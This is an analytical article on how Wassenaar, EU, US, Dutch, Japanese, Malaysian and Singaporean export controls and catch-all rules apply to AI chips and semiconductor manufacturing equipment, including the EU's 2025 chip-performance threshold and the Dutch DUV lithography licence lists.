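# Catch-all rules and allied export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

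## Control lists, catch-all rules and the Wassenaar consensus

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without an export licence from their government. The exporter tells a national authority what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and the authority approves, refuses or sets conditions. AI chips and the machines that make them fall under the rules for dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States has restricted sales of these chips and machines to China since October 2022. But some of the machines come from US allies and ship under the allies' own laws, so what China can buy also depends on rules made in The Hague, Tokyo and Brussels.

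Governments decide in two main ways which exports need a licence. Under a list control, they publish technical descriptions, and any item that fits one needs a licence, as a lithography machine (the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon) does because of its specifications. Under a catch-all control, an unlisted item needs a licence because of its intended use or user, as when an ordinary vacuum pump is going to a certain factory. Lawyers also use the terms end-use control, for a rule that depends on what the buyer will do with an item, and end-user control, for one that depends on who the buyer is. A catch-all extends such a rule to unlisted goods.

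Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, set out the three cases that the EU's catch-all has traditionally covered. The unlisted item may contribute to a programme for weapons of mass destruction, have a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or be a part for illegally exported military equipment. None of these cases mentions computing power, so whether they cover AI chips depends on how authorities interpret them. Exporters get a clearer answer from a control list, though someone has to write the entries and keep them current. A catch-all avoids that work but is effective only if the exporter or the authority knows where the goods will end up.

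Export controls on chips affect AI because developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised processors at once, and only a few factories can make those processors well. The factories rely on a small group of toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. Much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip comes from Tokyo Electron and several other Japanese firms, and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. A chipmaker can hardly build an advanced production line without buying from all three countries, so their governments have unusual leverage if they act together. If one of them does not, buyers can use its suppliers to get around the others' controls.

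### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

States usually coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that agrees on lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996, and it now has 42 members. Russia has belonged from the start, although the group's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, existed to keep technology away from the Soviet bloc. The membership list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) also includes the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, India and Ukraine. China is not on it, and neither is Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from.

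Members meet in Vienna, normally once a year in December, and decide by consensus, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Any member can therefore block a new entry to the control lists. The lists aren't directly binding, and each member writes them into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Russia's vote on the common list therefore gives it no say in whether the Dutch government allows a particular machine to be exported to Shanghai.

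A veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement still has wide effects because so many governments copy its control lists, and an item missing from them tends to be missing from many national lists too. Bromley and Brockmann explain that the EU's common list of controlled dual-use items, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, combines the lists of four regimes, Wassenaar and three others that cover missiles, nuclear supplies, and chemical and biological weapons. States outside the arrangement also borrow from its lists. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Wassenaar secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, called them a public good, open to any interested country.

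### What Russia has blocked and what has passed

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls every year from 2022 to 2024, although commentators often describe the arrangement as paralysed. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The arrangement's yearly statements don't support such a sweeping claim. At the first plenary after the invasion, members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the entry on high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) lists new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components.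 The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) adds sub-orbital spacecraft and the technology for making metal powders used in high-end 3D printing.

The trend is still downward. For 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement reported that it had updated and clarified entries, including those on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lighting, but it reported no new controls. The statements need careful reading because an "update" can loosen an entry as well as tighten it, and the chair reports only the changes that passed.

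It is harder to establish which proposals failed, because members keep their deliberations confidential. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure of several list additions to a Russian veto, and finds that members could still make incremental updates. The only source that comes close to naming the failed proposals is Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an online encyclopedia article and a weak source. It links the failures of 2022 and 2023 to quantum computers (Spain), chipmaking equipment (the Netherlands), and AI chips and lasers (the United States). Later government actions provide better evidence. The items that the United States and the EU went on to control on their own authority are largely quantum and semiconductor items, and both stated that the regime had not adopted them.

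The claim that Russia's membership leaves Wassenaar unable to act is too strong in general, but it is close to right for advanced chips. The existing list covers EUV machines because it includes any lithography tool whose light source has a wavelength below 193 nanometres, a rule members agreed on long before the war. Members have not since managed to extend the list to the technologies over which the United States and China now compete.

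### Agreeing without Russia

States can get around the veto by adopting a control outside the consensus body. A member first proposes the control in Vienna, and technical experts from the other members work on the wording and thresholds. When Russia objects, the states that wanted the control agree among themselves to use the text, and each puts it into national law. The matching rules adopted by this smaller group of like-minded states are called plurilateral controls, and some people call the method "Wassenaar minus one". The group has no treaty and doesn't need the consent of anyone outside it.

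Several countries, including the UK and Canada, had done this by mid-2024. The United States followed on 6 September with *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export licensing. The rule added controls on quantum computers and their components, some etching equipment and other chipmaking tools, metal 3D printing, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest generation of chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*, read the rule as largely an attempt to hold back AI in China and other adversaries. It does not cover finished AI chips, which Washington controls under separate rules.

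The new items need a licence for every destination. The bureau then removed most of the burden on its partners through a licence exception called "Implemented Export Controls", or IEC, which lets exporters ship an item without a licence to a country whose government has put an equivalent control on it. Eligibility is decided item by item, so a country that has matched the quantum controls but not the etching controls can receive only the quantum items under the exception. The bureau revises its table of eligible countries as more join. Where the exception does not apply, licence applications for a listed group of partners have a presumption of approval, while those for the country groups that include China and Russia face a presumption of denial. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* describes the result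 as a new plurilateral control regime. The exception also gives partners an incentive to adopt the controls, because doing so spares their own companies the licensing paperwork.

When a regime has unanimously agreed to a control, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally bases it on national security. Here no regime had done so, which was unusual, and the bureau added regional stability as a second legal ground.

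### The EU's update of November 2025

The EU found this harder than the United States did, because its common list was supposed to follow the regimes. Member states can add items on their own authority, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among those that did so for emerging technologies. That left the single market with several lists. The European Commission proposed a remedy in a January 2024 white paper. That May, EU foreign ministers and officials asked for a new law for the same purpose, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

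In the end the Commission used an existing law, Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation, which lets it amend Annex I by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers from the legislature. The amendment must be in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes". On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated that notice as the commitment Article 17(1) requires. It adopted the new list on 8 September and published it on 14 November as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The list took effect the next day.

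The reasoning is ingenious and a little strained. The Commission conceded in the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not yet added these items to its own list. The legal basis therefore rests on the difference between a commitment that states accept *as members* of a regime and one that the regime itself adopts. The wording of Article 17(1) allows this reading, though its drafters in 2021 were probably thinking of commitments adopted by the regime. A smaller problem is that Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the phrase about members fits only 26 of the 27 EU states.

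The new entries carry a 5 as their third character where the American ones carry a 9, and many of the numbers otherwise match. Quantum computers are 4A906 in the US list and 4A506 in Annex I; gate-all-around technology is 3E905 and 3E505. Unlike the US rule of 2024, the EU update also covers AI chips. Entry 3A501.a.16 controls any integrated circuit with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 6,000 or more, and entry 4A507 extends this to computers and assemblies that contain one. The measure is

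TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation),

summed over all the processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. In practice one takes the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the number of bits. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and speeds that rely on skipping zeros in the data do not.

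Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, so the entry does not cover it. Its successor, the H100, performs about 990 trillion, for a TPP of nearly 16,000. The European Commission's technical note appears to contain an error. It gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as an example of a TPP of 6,000, but the formula gives 4,800; the correct figure is 375 trillion. The example may come from the US chip rules, which use 4,800 as a threshold.

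A new measure was necessary because the older, consensus-based entry for computers counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so a chip built purely for AI could score zero even if it were among the most powerful in the world.

Lithography has a similar gap. Besides EUV, the old entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and it estimates that size as wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers). The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water, use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 50 nanometres for them, so the old entry does not cover them. The veto helped protect the 0.35 constant. New entry 3B501.f uses 0.25 instead, which gives about 36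 nanometres for the same machine, and the entry applies if the machine can also align one layer on another to within 1.5 nanometres.

### Uneven coverage and legitimacy

The main objection to plurilateral controls is that they replace one rule with many. Hogan Lovells point out that national lists can differ in language, legal form and coverage, and Akin warn of a patchwork inside the EU's single market. An exporter refused a licence in one country may have a competitor in a neighbouring country who doesn't need one. A list agreed by US allies is also easier to dismiss as one bloc's trade policy than a list that Russia, India and South Africa have all accepted. Countries that use the Wassenaar list as their template will not find the AI chip entry in it.

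The Commission argues that uniform EU controls are more effective and transparent and give companies a level playing field, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. Uniform controls deal with much of the patchwork of rules in Europe. The UK laid matching regulations before Parliament in the same week, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025). But EU member states still make the licensing decisions, so two authorities can apply the same list entry to the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions.

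The governments involved do not present the method as a replacement for Wassenaar. US law describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind and requires Washington to try to add its new items to the regime's list. SIPRI likewise found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes. The next Wassenaar plenary is due in December 2026, and nothing in the past four years suggests that Russia will drop its opposition to chip controls.

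The gaps matter less for chipmaking machines than for finished AI chips. Only a handful of countries make the machines, so controls in those countries cover most of the supply, and it makes no practical difference that Argentina, for example, has not restricted exports of immersion scanners. Finished AI chips are small and sold all over the world, and a trading company in a country without such controls can buy and resell them.

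## How catch-all rules reach AI chips in the EU and other partner countries

Since November 2025, EU exporters have needed permission to send the most powerful AI chips out of the Union, because Annex I now lists them. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's A100 fall below the threshold, so an authority that wants to stop a sale of them has to use a catch-all or a national list. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the rules for both and applies directly in all 27 member states, though each state enforces it through its own officials.

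### The uses that Article 4 covers

Article 4 requires a licence for an unlisted item once the authority has told the exporter, in an informed notice, that the item is or may be intended for certain uses. Point (a) covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them, point (b) covers a military end use if the purchasing country or the destination is under an arms embargo, and point (c) covers parts for illegally exported military equipment. Because "may be intended" is enough, the authority can send a notice without proof of what the buyer plans.

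An exporter who has received no notice but is aware of such a use must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Article 4 sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't require the exporter to hold the goods in the meantime, which leaves both points to national law. Under Article 4(3), a member state may also require a licence whenever the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses.

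The definition of a military end use depends on what the buyer does with the item, so it isn't enough that the buyer belongs to the armed forces. It covers building the item into equipment on a member state's military list. It also covers using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in a factory that makes it. An AI chip inside the guidance computer of an attack drone easily meets the definition. A server in an army data centre that sorts satellite images probably doesn't, because nobody is building it into a weapon or using it to make one. But if engineers simulate a new fighter's wing on the same server, an authority could argue that it is analytical equipment used for development.

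Article 5 has a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items that might be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, even if the destination is not under an arms embargo. But it applies only to items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it does not cover a general-purpose AI server, even if a police force buys it to analyse intercepted messages.

### Whether China is under an arms embargo

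Whether point (b) covers sales to China depends on how the regulation defines an arms embargo. An embargo counts only if it comes from "a decision or a common position adopted by the Council", a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Neither the OSCE nor the Security Council has imposed one on China. The EU's own embargo dates from the European Council's meeting in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square.

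The European Council consists of heads of state and government and is a different body from the Council, where ministers adopt legislation. It issued a declaration in Madrid. *Testimony of Richard F. Grimmett*, given to the US Senate, describes the text as a brief political statement that listed the embargo alongside measures such as suspending high-level contacts and cutting back cultural and scientific programmes. Common positions became available as a legal instrument only when the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993.

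On a literal reading, the 1989 declaration does not count as an arms embargo, so Article 4(1)(b) does not cover military uses in China. The counterargument is that the EU itself calls the declaration an arms embargo, that it is still in force, and that the drafters can hardly have meant to leave out a military power as large as China. The literal reading seems better. The definition is a closed list of legal forms, and exporters who break licensing rules can go to prison, so a court would probably want clearer wording before extending it.

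EU member states have never agreed on the scope of the arms embargo on China or applied it evenly, according to *China*, an entry in the embargo database of the Belgian peace research institute GRIP. The Swedish government's *Sanctions against China* calls the embargo political and not legally binding, and explains that each state interprets it under its own law. Both sources describe the ban on selling weapons and don't discuss Article 4. Still, if governments disagree about which weapons the embargo covers, they are unlikely to agree on what it means for unlisted servers.

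The embargo can also matter later, when an authority is deciding on a licence application. Article 15 requires authorities to take account of foreign and security policy, and a political declaration can count as part of that. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that Dutch policy is country-neutral, that officials judge each application separately, and that the arms embargo is one factor they consider. This statement describes how the Netherlands decides on applications, not whether a Dutch company selling an unlisted item has to apply.

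The UK has removed the doubt by legislation. It inherited the EU's older dual-use regulation when it left, then changed the wording so that an embargo counts if British law lists the destination. In May 2022 it added China, Hong Kong and Macau to the listed destinations, according to *NTE 2022/17* (2022), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the UK licensing body. The notice states that the partial arms embargo itself stayed the same, but the military end-use controls would now apply. Ministers had also widened those controls to cover more kinds of military use. The EU could make similar changes, but it would have to amend the regulation or adopt a formal Council decision on China, and such a foreign-policy decision normally needs every member state's agreement.

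### An unlisted server and a reseller

Suppose a distributor in an EU state gets an order from a reseller in Malaysia for twenty servers, each with one or two A100 chips. Assume the servers match no other entry in Annex I. (A larger machine with the same chips might, because the older computer entry is based on 64-bit speed.) The reseller won't name its customer, and the technical contact turns out to work at a Chinese military research institute.

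In any member state, the distributor needs a licence if the authority sends it an informed notice. Officials must still base the notice on one of the uses in Article 4. If intelligence suggests that the institute designs nuclear-capable missiles, they can use point (a), which applies to every destination. If they know only that the customer is military, they must use point (b). They then have to treat China as the real destination despite the Malaysian address, accept the 1989 declaration as an embargo, and show that the work may fit the definition of a military end use.

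If instead the authority has heard nothing, but the distributor reads in an email that the institute wants the servers for missile work of that kind, the distributor must report this, whichever EU member state it is in. If the email mentions a fighter aircraft, the duty to report again depends on the embargo question, because it covers only the uses in paragraph 1. In a state that takes the literal view, the distributor could be certain that the Chinese air force will benefit and still have nothing to report under Article 4.

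The differences between member states are largest when the distributor has only a suspicion. *Information Note Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 8 May 2026, shows that 16 states have rules under Article 4(3) and 11 do not. The European Commission compiled it from governments' notifications. The 16 are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium is only partly covered, because its notified rules apply to Flanders and Wallonia. The 11 without rules include Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland.

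An Irish distributor with grounds to suspect missile work therefore needs a licence before it ships. A German distributor in the same position has no such duty under Article 4(3), though it can ask the authority for advice. If the Irish distributor suspects only conventional military work, whether it needs a licence depends on whether the destination is under an arms embargo, because Article 4(3) refers to the same list of uses.

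The number of states with a suspicion rule appears to have grown. In February 2022, *EU charts Member State implementation of new dual-use regulation measures*, an article in the trade journal WorldECR, found that few countries had one and named seven, including the Netherlands. By 2026 the Netherlands was listed as having no such rule. Some of the increase comes from new law. Ireland's rule took effect in August 2024, and Romania's is based on a 2022 ordinance. Some of it may only reflect better reporting, since Italy's rule has been in force since 2018 and Hungary's decree dates from 2011.

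Many AI servers come from factories in Asia, and a European trader can arrange a sale without the goods ever entering the EU. The regulation calls this brokering. In other cases foreign goods only pass through a European port or airport, which is transit. The EU-wide rules on both cover items in Annex I, and each state chooses whether to extend them to unlisted ones. The Official Journal of the European Union records 15 states that have done so for brokering and 17 for transit, one of them partially. The combinations vary a good deal:

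| Member state | Licence on suspicion (Article 4(3)) | Unlisted items: brokering (Article 6(3)) | Unlisted items: transit (Article 7(3)) | National measures (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | No | No | No | Yes |
| Belgium | Partially | No | Partially | No |
| Poland | No | No | No | No |

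A company may have some choice about which EU country's rules apply to it. Under Article 12(2), an exporter applies for a licence in the state where it is established, and the regulation normally treats the firm that holds the contract with the foreign buyer as the exporter. A group with subsidiaries in Dublin and Frankfurt could sign the contract in Frankfurt and avoid the Irish suspicion rule. If the reseller is in another EU country, the sale to it is not an export. Article 11(2) lets the sending state require a licence for such a transfer, but only if the seller or the authority *knows* that the goods will leave the EU, and only if a direct export would have needed a licence.

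Member states share their licence refusals with each other. When one has refused a licence, another must consult it before licensing an "essentially identical" transaction, meaning one with near-identical goods and the same end user or consignee. The second state can still grant the licence. The duty to consult arises only when someone has applied for a licence, and a smuggling network's new front company may not match the earlier refusal.

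### National lists and Article 10

A member state that finds Article 4 too narrow can use Article 9 to ban or require a licence for exports of specific items outside Annex I, for reasons of public security or human rights. The resulting national list is a list control, although people often discuss it together with catch-alls. It applies to the items it names without anyone having to show a military use. The Netherlands made its licence requirement for chipmaking machines under Article 9.

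Nineteen states have notified measures under Article 9 and eight have not. The nineteen include Bulgaria, Czechia and Denmark, whose measures only give the government a power to restrict exports and name no goods. Germany's detailed list covers quantum computers, cryogenic chips and cooling systems, equipment for dry etching, certain electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. None of its electronics or computer entries covers AI processors. According to the Bundestag's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024), an amendment to Germany's foreign trade ordinance, the government added emerging technologies to promote their development while preventing their uncontrolled spread for military purposes.

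National entries can specify destinations as well as goods. Germany controls certain fermenters only if they are going to Iran or North Korea, while its chip and quantum entries mostly apply everywhere outside the EU and a short list of close partners. A government could therefore write an entry for mid-range AI chips that applied only to China, but it would have to publish the entry and give its precise reasons to the Commission and the other member states. This would attract much more attention than an informed notice to a single company.

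Article 10 lets one state use another's list. If Germany lists an item and the Commission has published the entry, the Dutch authority can tell a Dutch exporter that it needs a licence for the same item if the item may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. SIPRI calls these "transmissible controls", a term that can mislead because the German entry does not itself bind Dutch exporters. It gives Dutch officials a legal basis to notify exporters case by case.

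Article 10 has an advantage over Article 4 for AI chips because it requires neither an arms embargo nor a narrowly defined military end use. If one member state listed the A100, every other member state could stop a suspicious sale to a Chinese army data centre on grounds of public security. But Article 10 does not require exporters to report such sales, and member states cannot extend it to cases where an exporter only suspects a problem, so it has no effect until officials learn of the sale.

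### Japan, Malaysia and Singapore

Japan recently made exporters responsible for more of the checking. Under its older rules on conventional weapons, a company selling unlisted goods to a country such as China needed a licence only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had sent it a notice. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of specified high-risk goods have had to check the use and the user themselves, and apply for a licence if they find a link to conventional weapons, regardless of China's status under an arms embargo. The EU asks an exporter who knows of such a link to report it, whereas Japan requires a licence application. Unlisted goods outside the specified group still need a licence under these rules only if the ministry sends a notice.

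The same revision deals with diversion through Japan's closest partners. Japan used to exempt exports to these partners from the catch-all, which made those countries attractive to anyone planning to resell. The ministry can now send a notice for these exports too.

Diversion is more likely in Malaysia than in most of Japan's close partners, because Malaysia has many data centres and a large electronics trade. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin required a permit. The ministry did not add the chips to Malaysia's control list, though it said it was considering doing so. It relied instead on the catch-all in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a trader who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The Malaysian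 duty applies from suspicion and includes transit, while EU law leaves both matters to each member state. The measure covers only US-origin chips, which ties it closely to US controls and excludes Chinese-made chips of the same speed.

Singapore has used criminal law against suspected diversion. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The Dell and Supermicro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went on from Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors valued the case at about US$390 million. The government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but will not tolerate companies using deception to get around them. A fraud charge fits that position because prosecutors have to prove a lie to the supplier and don't need a Singaporean licence requirement for the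 chips. But if a reseller makes no promises about the destination, there may be no lie to prosecute.

### Flexibility and detection

The argument for catch-all rules is that chipmakers can easily design around a list. They can build a processor that scores just under the EU's performance threshold of 6,000, and a buyer can compensate by ordering more of them. Under a catch-all, an authority with good intelligence can stop such a sale the same week, while adding an entry to Annex I takes months or years. The authority can also do this without restricting the thousands of ordinary customers who buy the same hardware for hospitals and universities.

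That flexibility creates uncertainty for exporters, who may receive a notice after signing a contract. Bromley and Brockmann report that industry associations have complained that member states apply catch-alls very differently. In 2016 the Commission proposed making a catch-all decision in one state apply across the EU. The member states' governments, acting through the Council, rejected this, along with the European Parliament's proposal to make penalties similar across the EU. The maximum prison term for breaking dual-use rules ranged from 3 years in Slovakia to 30 in France. The 2021 regulation instead set up a forum where licensing and enforcement officials exchange information. It is the first EU body on dual-use controls to formally include enforcement agencies.

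Detection is the more serious weakness for finished AI chips. A server fits on a pallet, works anywhere with power and cooling, and may pass through several resellers before anyone switches it on. The first exporter often knows only what the reseller says about the final customer. Article 4 also gives the exporter little reason to find out more, because the EU-wide duty to report applies to what an exporter is "aware" of and, unlike Article 5, does not mention due diligence. In the 11 states without a suspicion rule, a distributor that asks the reseller no questions has fewer obligations under Article 4 than one that asks and gets a worrying answer.

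## Dutch and Japanese licence lists for chipmaking equipment

The Dutch and Japanese governments wrote national list controls for chipmaking equipment, so a machine that matches a published description now needs a licence whoever the buyer is. They could have relied on catch-all rules and sent informed notices to a handful of companies, because a lithography machine is much harder to hide than a server. It is about the size of a bus, costs tens of millions of euros and needs the maker's engineers to install it, so the seller knows which factory is getting it.

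A catch-all works poorly for these machines because most Chinese chip factories are commercial businesses, and their chips could end up in phones, data centres or missiles. A Dutch official using Article 4 would have to identify a possible military end use and deal with the unsettled question of the China embargo. Under Article 9, a public-security reason for controlling that type of machine is enough.

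### The understanding of January 2023

The United States restricted its own sales in October 2022 and then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). In late January 2023, news organisations reported that officials from the three countries had reached an understanding in Washington. The governments published no text, so outsiders cannot check what each promised. A law firm's briefing, Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023), describes the understanding as an agreement to restrict exports to China.

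The ministers were more guarded. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, wrote to parliament on 8 March that talks with international partners had also shown a need for national controls (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, acknowledged discussions with Washington and The Hague but denied that Japan was conforming to the American rules. Nishimura's remarks appear in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls.

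The wording of the Dutch and Japanese lists is better evidence of coordination. Both 2023 lists cover machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, and both specify a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or less between steps and a working temperature of 685 °C or lower. The two ministries are unlikely to have chosen the same figures independently. The rest of the lists differ considerably, partly because each country focused on equipment its own companies make. The understanding probably settled the aim and some shared entries, and left each government to write its own law.

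### The Dutch decree of June 2023

Schreinemacher told parliament that the government would have preferred a multilateral control and would propose one in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Russia could block it, and the government wanted to control the technology soon, so it prepared a national list in parallel. Schreinemacher also wanted companies to know exactly what to expect.

The same letter set out three aims for Dutch licensing of chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is hard to reconcile with the grounds that Article 9 allows. The explanatory note to the decree is closer to the regulation and refers to public security throughout. If the government refused a licence mainly to protect the Dutch lead in lithography, the exporter might have a reasonable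 case in court.

The Dutch government published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) in its official gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June 2023. Since 1 September 2023, the decree has prohibited exports of the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. It covers only exports out of the EU, so a shipment from ASML's base in Veldhoven to a factory in Dresden needs no licence under it.

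The first version listed six kinds of equipment:

- advanced DUV immersion lithography machines;
- machines that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
- machines that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium at low temperature;
- machines that fill gaps of less than 25 nanometres between metal lines with insulating material, without leaving holes;
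- EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask carrying the circuit pattern;
- machines for making those pellicles.

The decree also covers specially designed parts and related software and technology. The list included products from ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, as well as from ASML, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

An exporter applies for a licence to Dutch customs, through its Central Import and Export Office, and names the destination, the recipient and the end user. Officials can ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement of end use (Bird & Bird, 2023). The application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, can also be used for a trial application. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions,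 or if foreign and security policy requires it.

Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence under which ASML was shipping its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines to a few Chinese customers. Such machines take many months to build, so a seller that holds a licence may still lose it before delivery.

### Which lithography machines the limits catch

The decree's lithography entry sets two tests, one for resolution and one for overlay. The resolution test uses the formula with the 0.25 constant that the EU later adopted in Annex I, and a machine meets it if the result is 45 nanometres or less. For light of 193 nanometres, the lens needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07:

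193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 45 nm

A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. The best dry machines reach about 0.93, which gives a resolution of 52 nanometres, too coarse for the entry to cover. Immersion machines can exceed 1 because water bends light more than air does, and the best of them easily meet the resolution test. In practice the resolution test separates immersion machines from dry ones, and the overlay test separates newer immersion machines from older ones.

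Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips. It matters most when a factory uses DUV machines to make features too fine for a single exposure. The factory splits the pattern in two and prints the second set of lines between the first. Suppose the finished lines and the gaps between them should each be 20 nanometres wide. If the second exposure is 1.5 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nanometres. With an error of 2.4 nanometres, they alternate between 17.6 and 22.4, and more of the chips are likely to fail.

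The decree measures overlay as "dedicated chuck overlay", which compares two patterns printed by the same machine. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. The 2023 limit was 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered the NXT:2000i and the models that followed it but left out the NXT:1980i, whose specified overlay is about 1.6 nanometres. Flaherty, in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, mentions 2.5 nanometres in connection with the NXT:2000i, but that figure is for matching between different machines, which the decree does not test.

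Controlling machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres but not 1.6 was awkward because a factory can use the older machine for much of the same work, with more errors and more wasted wafers. On 7 September 2024 the government added a second entry for machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which brought in the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), gives as its reason that these machines can also help make chips for advanced military uses.

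### How licensing moved from Washington to The Hague

Some sales of the two older models already needed a US licence. US export law normally applies to a foreign-made machine only if its US content exceeds the de minimis threshold, which is 25% for most goods going to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed that threshold for immersion machines in the 1.50 to 2.40 nanometre band if the buyer would use them to develop or make advanced chips. A single controlled American component could then bring an ASML machine under US jurisdiction.

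The rule, section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations, does not cover a machine that is on the control list of the country from which it is first exported. This exception took effect for the two models when the Dutch government listed them. ASML (2024) announced the same day that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for export licences for both models. It called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

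The US rule applied only to machines going to advanced factories, while the Dutch entry that replaced it in September 2024 covers every customer outside the EU. Before then, a Chinese factory making older kinds of chips could probably have bought ASML's NXT:1980i without any licence, but ASML has needed one since. Licensing decisions also passed to officials who answer to the Dutch parliament. Under section 734.4(a)(3), the US requirement doesn't apply if the exporting country lists the machine, however strictly that country decides applications, so the Dutch government could in principle approve a sale that the US would have refused.

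Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, described the expansion as a security decision and did not mention the US rule. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) adds that officials assess each application separately and that the measure is not an export ban. The Dutch government may have regarded the older machines as a risk, and the expansion also gave it back control over exports by its most valuable company.

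### Measuring equipment and the move to Annex I

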